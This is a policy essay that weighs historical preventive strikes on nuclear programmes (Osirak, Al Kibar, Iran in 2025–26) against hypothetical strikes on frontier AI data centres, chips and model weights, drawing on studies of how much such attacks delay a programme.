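In their second study, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined whether attacks work, counting 16 between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. Fuhrmann gives examples of both problems in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. British commandos failed to destroy a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, and a bombing raid a year later set back production by only a few months. In the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi nuclear sites escaped damage partly because the United States didn't know about them.

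Only two of the attacks came in peacetime, and Israel carried out both, each time against a single unfinished reactor. Even if both count as successes, two out of two is compatible with a true success rate as low as 16%, at 95% confidence. A tally of completed attacks also leaves out those that governments thought too difficult or too dangerous. In the 1980s, for example, India approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant and dropped it at the last minute.

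Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attacks delayed a nuclear programme when they came well before the target was close to a bomb. That is also when an attacker has the weakest legal case and can expect the most condemnation.

### Osirak, 1981

France agreed in 1975 to supply Iraq with the Osirak research reactor. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it began operating.

Israel had years of warning. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the reactor purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israel approached Iran about joint strikes in 1977, according to Fuhrmann. In April 1979 Israeli agents damaged the reactor's core at a factory in France, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. The air raid came nearly six years after Saddam's statement and 26 months after the sabotage.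 The reactor took so long to build that Israel could try sabotage first, see that it hadn't been enough, and still bomb the reactor in time.

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later claimed that the raid had delayed Iraq by as many as 15 years. Many people also credit it with keeping Iraq from having a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter rejects both claims, partly because the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. Estimates of its output varied widely, and the last column here divides them into 5 kilograms, about the least that the most sophisticated kind of bomb needs:

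| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

Iraq might not have been able to build a bomb that used so little plutonium, and all these times assume nobody intervened. Reiter thinks somebody would have. Diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, while French technicians were on site filing daily reports. France also supplied the fuel and could have stopped.

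After the raid, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's account, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to scatter their facilities, disguise them and hide their heat from reconnaissance. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it accepted inspections, so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere.

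Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter calls the raid's best defender, argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, and that enrichment proved too hard to master by 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq had made real progress. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and plans for 1,000 more. Jafar expected enough material for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Iraq also had unsolved problems in designing the weapon, which would have delayed a bomb made from either material.

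Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, accepts part of each argument. She finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route, but also triggered a covert weapons programme that hadn't existed before. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. She and Reiter disagree about what Iraq was doing before the raid. Reiter says that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon, but his source is Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whose reliability other insiders dispute. Braut-Hegghammer describes the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by CNAS, a Washington think tank, in 2012). Her account seems safer, since she had Iraqi materials that outsiders couldn't use before the 2003 invasion.

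Neither can prove how much of the later growth the raid caused. Jafar was back at work within about three months, which suggests the raid played a part. But Iraq had been at war with Iran since 1980, which gave it another good reason to want a bomb.

The rough formula for lost work, $xB$, would have made Osirak look like a triumph. Israel destroyed essentially all of Iraq's route to plutonium, and France never rebuilt the reactor. The formula assumes, however, that the victim goes on trying to do the same thing with the same effort. Suppose a programme still needs $L$ years of work at its present pace, and a strike adds $D$ years. If the victim then works $k$ times as fast, it finishes after $(L+D)/k$ years. The strike therefore brings the result forward if

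$$k > 1 + \frac{D}{L}.$$

A programme that was ten years from success and lost five would have to work 1.5 times as fast to finish on its original date ($k = 1.5$). The staff of Iraq's programme grew more than seventeenfold, though staff numbers are a poor guide to speed, and Iraq still had no bomb ten years later.

### Al Kibar, 2007

Israel's second peacetime raid, in September 2007, destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. That reactor had not started operating either.

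The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first phoned George W. Bush in 2007 to ask him to bomb the reactor. According to Fuhrmann, Bush thought the mission would be easy for the air force, but feared "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification. Israel bombed it alone later that year, less than nine months after the call. Olmert already knew about the reactor when he called, so the time between discovery and strike was longer.

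Syria had put its programme in one place and depended on a foreign partner to build it. After the raid, Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, from learning more. Few governments condemned Israel. 19FortyFive, an opinion site, counts the raid as a success. It says nobody found any Syrian plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and if so, Israel destroyed the core of the programme in one night.

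Al Kibar is the best case for striking early, but the least like a leading AI programme. A closer equivalent to Al Kibar would be a poor country whose only large cluster was in one building that foreigners were still constructing for it. In a policy brief, Harvard's Belfer Center distinguishes attacks on a suspicious research reactor from attacks on a state that is mastering every stage of making nuclear fuel, and expects the delays to differ. A frontier developer already knows how to build advanced models, so it is much more like the second kind of target.

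### Iran since June 2025

Iran had many sites, a large trained workforce and a stock of material close to weapons grade. On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States later joined.

Finding the main targets was easy. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that the three sites the United States hit (Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan) were all declared to the IAEA and subject to its inspections. Deciding to bomb them took much longer. The bombing started eleven months after the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said in July 2024 that Iran's breakout time (the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb) was probably down to one or two weeks.

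Iran may have hoped that being so close to a bomb would protect it, since an attack might push it to finish one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) examines this theory and warns that such a position can also invite a preventive attack, as Iran's did. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack was unlikely, partly because Israel and Iran had no history of open war. By 2025 both countries had been involved in two years of regional conflict, so the attack is more consistent with their theory than it first appears.

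#### How long was the delay?

Estimates of the damage range from a delay of a few months to total destruction. An early US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay to a possible weapon at less than six months, according to *Military force may have delayed Iran's nuclear ambitions*. President Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* called the setback temporary, because Iran still had the capability and critical materials to rebuild it. When a second war began in February 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) argued that the first round of strikes had already largely neutralised the programme.

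Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. An enrichment plant is capacity, like a training cluster. Uranium enriched to 60% is stored work, like a checkpoint, and needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% used in a weapon. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one that had never been inspected. Someone who counts plants will therefore see a programme in ruins, but someone more worried about the stored uranium will note that Iran might need only a small hidden plant to enrich it to weapons grade. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* likewise says that the length of the setback depends on the damage to buildings, whether Iran can still get at its uranium, and whether its underground sites survived.

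#### What the inspectors know

Before the strikes, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily and put the stock of 60% enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms. As of its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the agency can't verify where any of it is, or where another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium is, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of material like the 60% uranium, according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025).

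The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March that he believed a large quantity of the most enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. ABC Color's *El OIEA pide a Irán cooperación* (2026) reports that by 18 November he would say only that the agency couldn't tell where the material was or what had happened to it. The agency can't rule out that Iran has diverted some of it.

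Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Seventeen months later the agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, which the attackers bombed. Fuhrmann and Kreps were right when they warned in 2012 that Iran might have sites missing from any target list.

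Inspectors' access has worsened over time. In November 2025 Grossi told the IAEA's board that inspectors were back at many of the sites that the June attacks had not affected (IAEA, 2025). A year later they could visit only the power station at Bushehr. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that in September the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iran now argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. The US State Department is offering a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that the United States is also short of information.

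Before the attacks, Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute predicted that Iran would try to rebuild in hidden or deeply buried sites, and that more strikes might be necessary in the following months and years. The second war came about eight months after the first. When the IAEA reported in June 2026, after three months of that war, its overall assessment of the nuclear programme had hardly changed, according to Shafaq News. This is weak evidence about the damage, because no inspectors were at the bombed sites, but it means the second campaign did not resolve the uncertainty left by the first.

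### Time to decide

Governments took months or years to decide on these strikes, and they had that time because the nuclear programmes progressed slowly. Israel watched Osirak for almost six years. The longest training run that makes economic sense lasts about nine months, and the first copy of the model could leave the site within hours. If a government deliberated over a training run for as long as Israel deliberated over Osirak, the model would have been on sale for years by the time the government bombed the site.

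These delays arose partly because Israel had no reason to hurry while the reactor was unfinished. A government facing a shorter deadline might decide faster. But al Kibar was urgent enough for Israel to act alone, and diplomacy still came first.

A data centre under construction is a better match for a reactor under construction, and it also gives a rival a long warning. Bombing it before the chips arrive would be the equivalent of the strike on Osirak. It would have the same political drawback, since the attacker would be bombing a building that was not yet in use and might have been meant for serving chatbots.

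### Uranium and weights

Iran can move its 440.9 kilograms of uranium but can't copy it. If it divided the stock equally among ten hiding places and an attacker destroyed nine, about 44 kilograms would remain. The IAEA estimates that the full stock would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further, so the remainder would be enough for roughly one.

If a developer keeps a complete copy of its weights in each of ten places and an attacker destroys nine, the developer still has the full weights. Even an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others, has only a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of destroying all ten, and a 12% chance of destroying them all if there are 20.

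Copies of model weights are also harder to count than uranium. Inspectors who got back into Iran could weigh the uranium they found and stop looking if it matched the old total of 440.9 kilograms. There is no such total for copies of weights. An inspector who found ten could not know whether there was an eleventh, so the kind of uncertainty that now surrounds Iran's uranium would be permanent.

### Starving a programme

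Chips are a more promising parallel. Osirak depended on a single supplier, France, which refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid. Iraq then bought centrifuge technology from West Germany and uranium ore from Brazil, Portugal and Niger. It could do so because bomb material can be made in more than one way and several countries sold the equipment. A developer cut off from advanced chips has fewer alternative suppliers, since a handful of companies design and make nearly all of them.

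Cutting off supplies would work more slowly against a cluster than against a reactor. France could have stopped Osirak by withholding fresh fuel, and Reiter thinks this would have worked better than bombing. Chips last for years and need electricity but no further deliveries from their maker, so an embargo alone would leave an existing cluster running. It would do most harm after a strike, when destroyed chips would need replacing.

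Developers can also change methods, as Iraq did when it moved from plutonium to uranium. They might spread a run over several smaller sites or accept older chips. They probably couldn't increase their effort as much as Iraq did, because the AI industry is already spending heavily, whereas Saddam had been spending little on a disorganised programme. $k$ is unlikely to rise far above 1 for a leading American developer just because the government is angry, but it could rise a great deal for a small programme in a rich or determined state. A strike on such a programme could produce a larger and more secretive one.

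The later programme would also be harder to see, because a government that expected another attack could restrict the permits, announcements and local news that reveal data centres. The heat from a gigawatt data centre would be much harder to hide than Iraq's workshops were. Still, Iran went from near-daily inspections to almost none, and an attacker should expect to have a worse target list for a second strike.

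### Targets with nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed them, but the states most likely to lead in AI have large nuclear arsenals. Fuhrmann describes several plans to attack the nuclear sites of states that already had the bomb. Some American officials called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China in 1969, but neither attack took place. In his survey, only Iraq carried out such an attack, firing missiles at Israel's Dimona plant during the 1991 war that came nowhere near hitting it.

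President John F. Kennedy faced a choice more like the one that worries the proponents of MAIM. He feared a Chinese bomb and considered sabotage and even nuclear strikes to prevent it. Although the United States had many nuclear weapons and China had none, American officials thought the military consequences of acting would be too severe, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.
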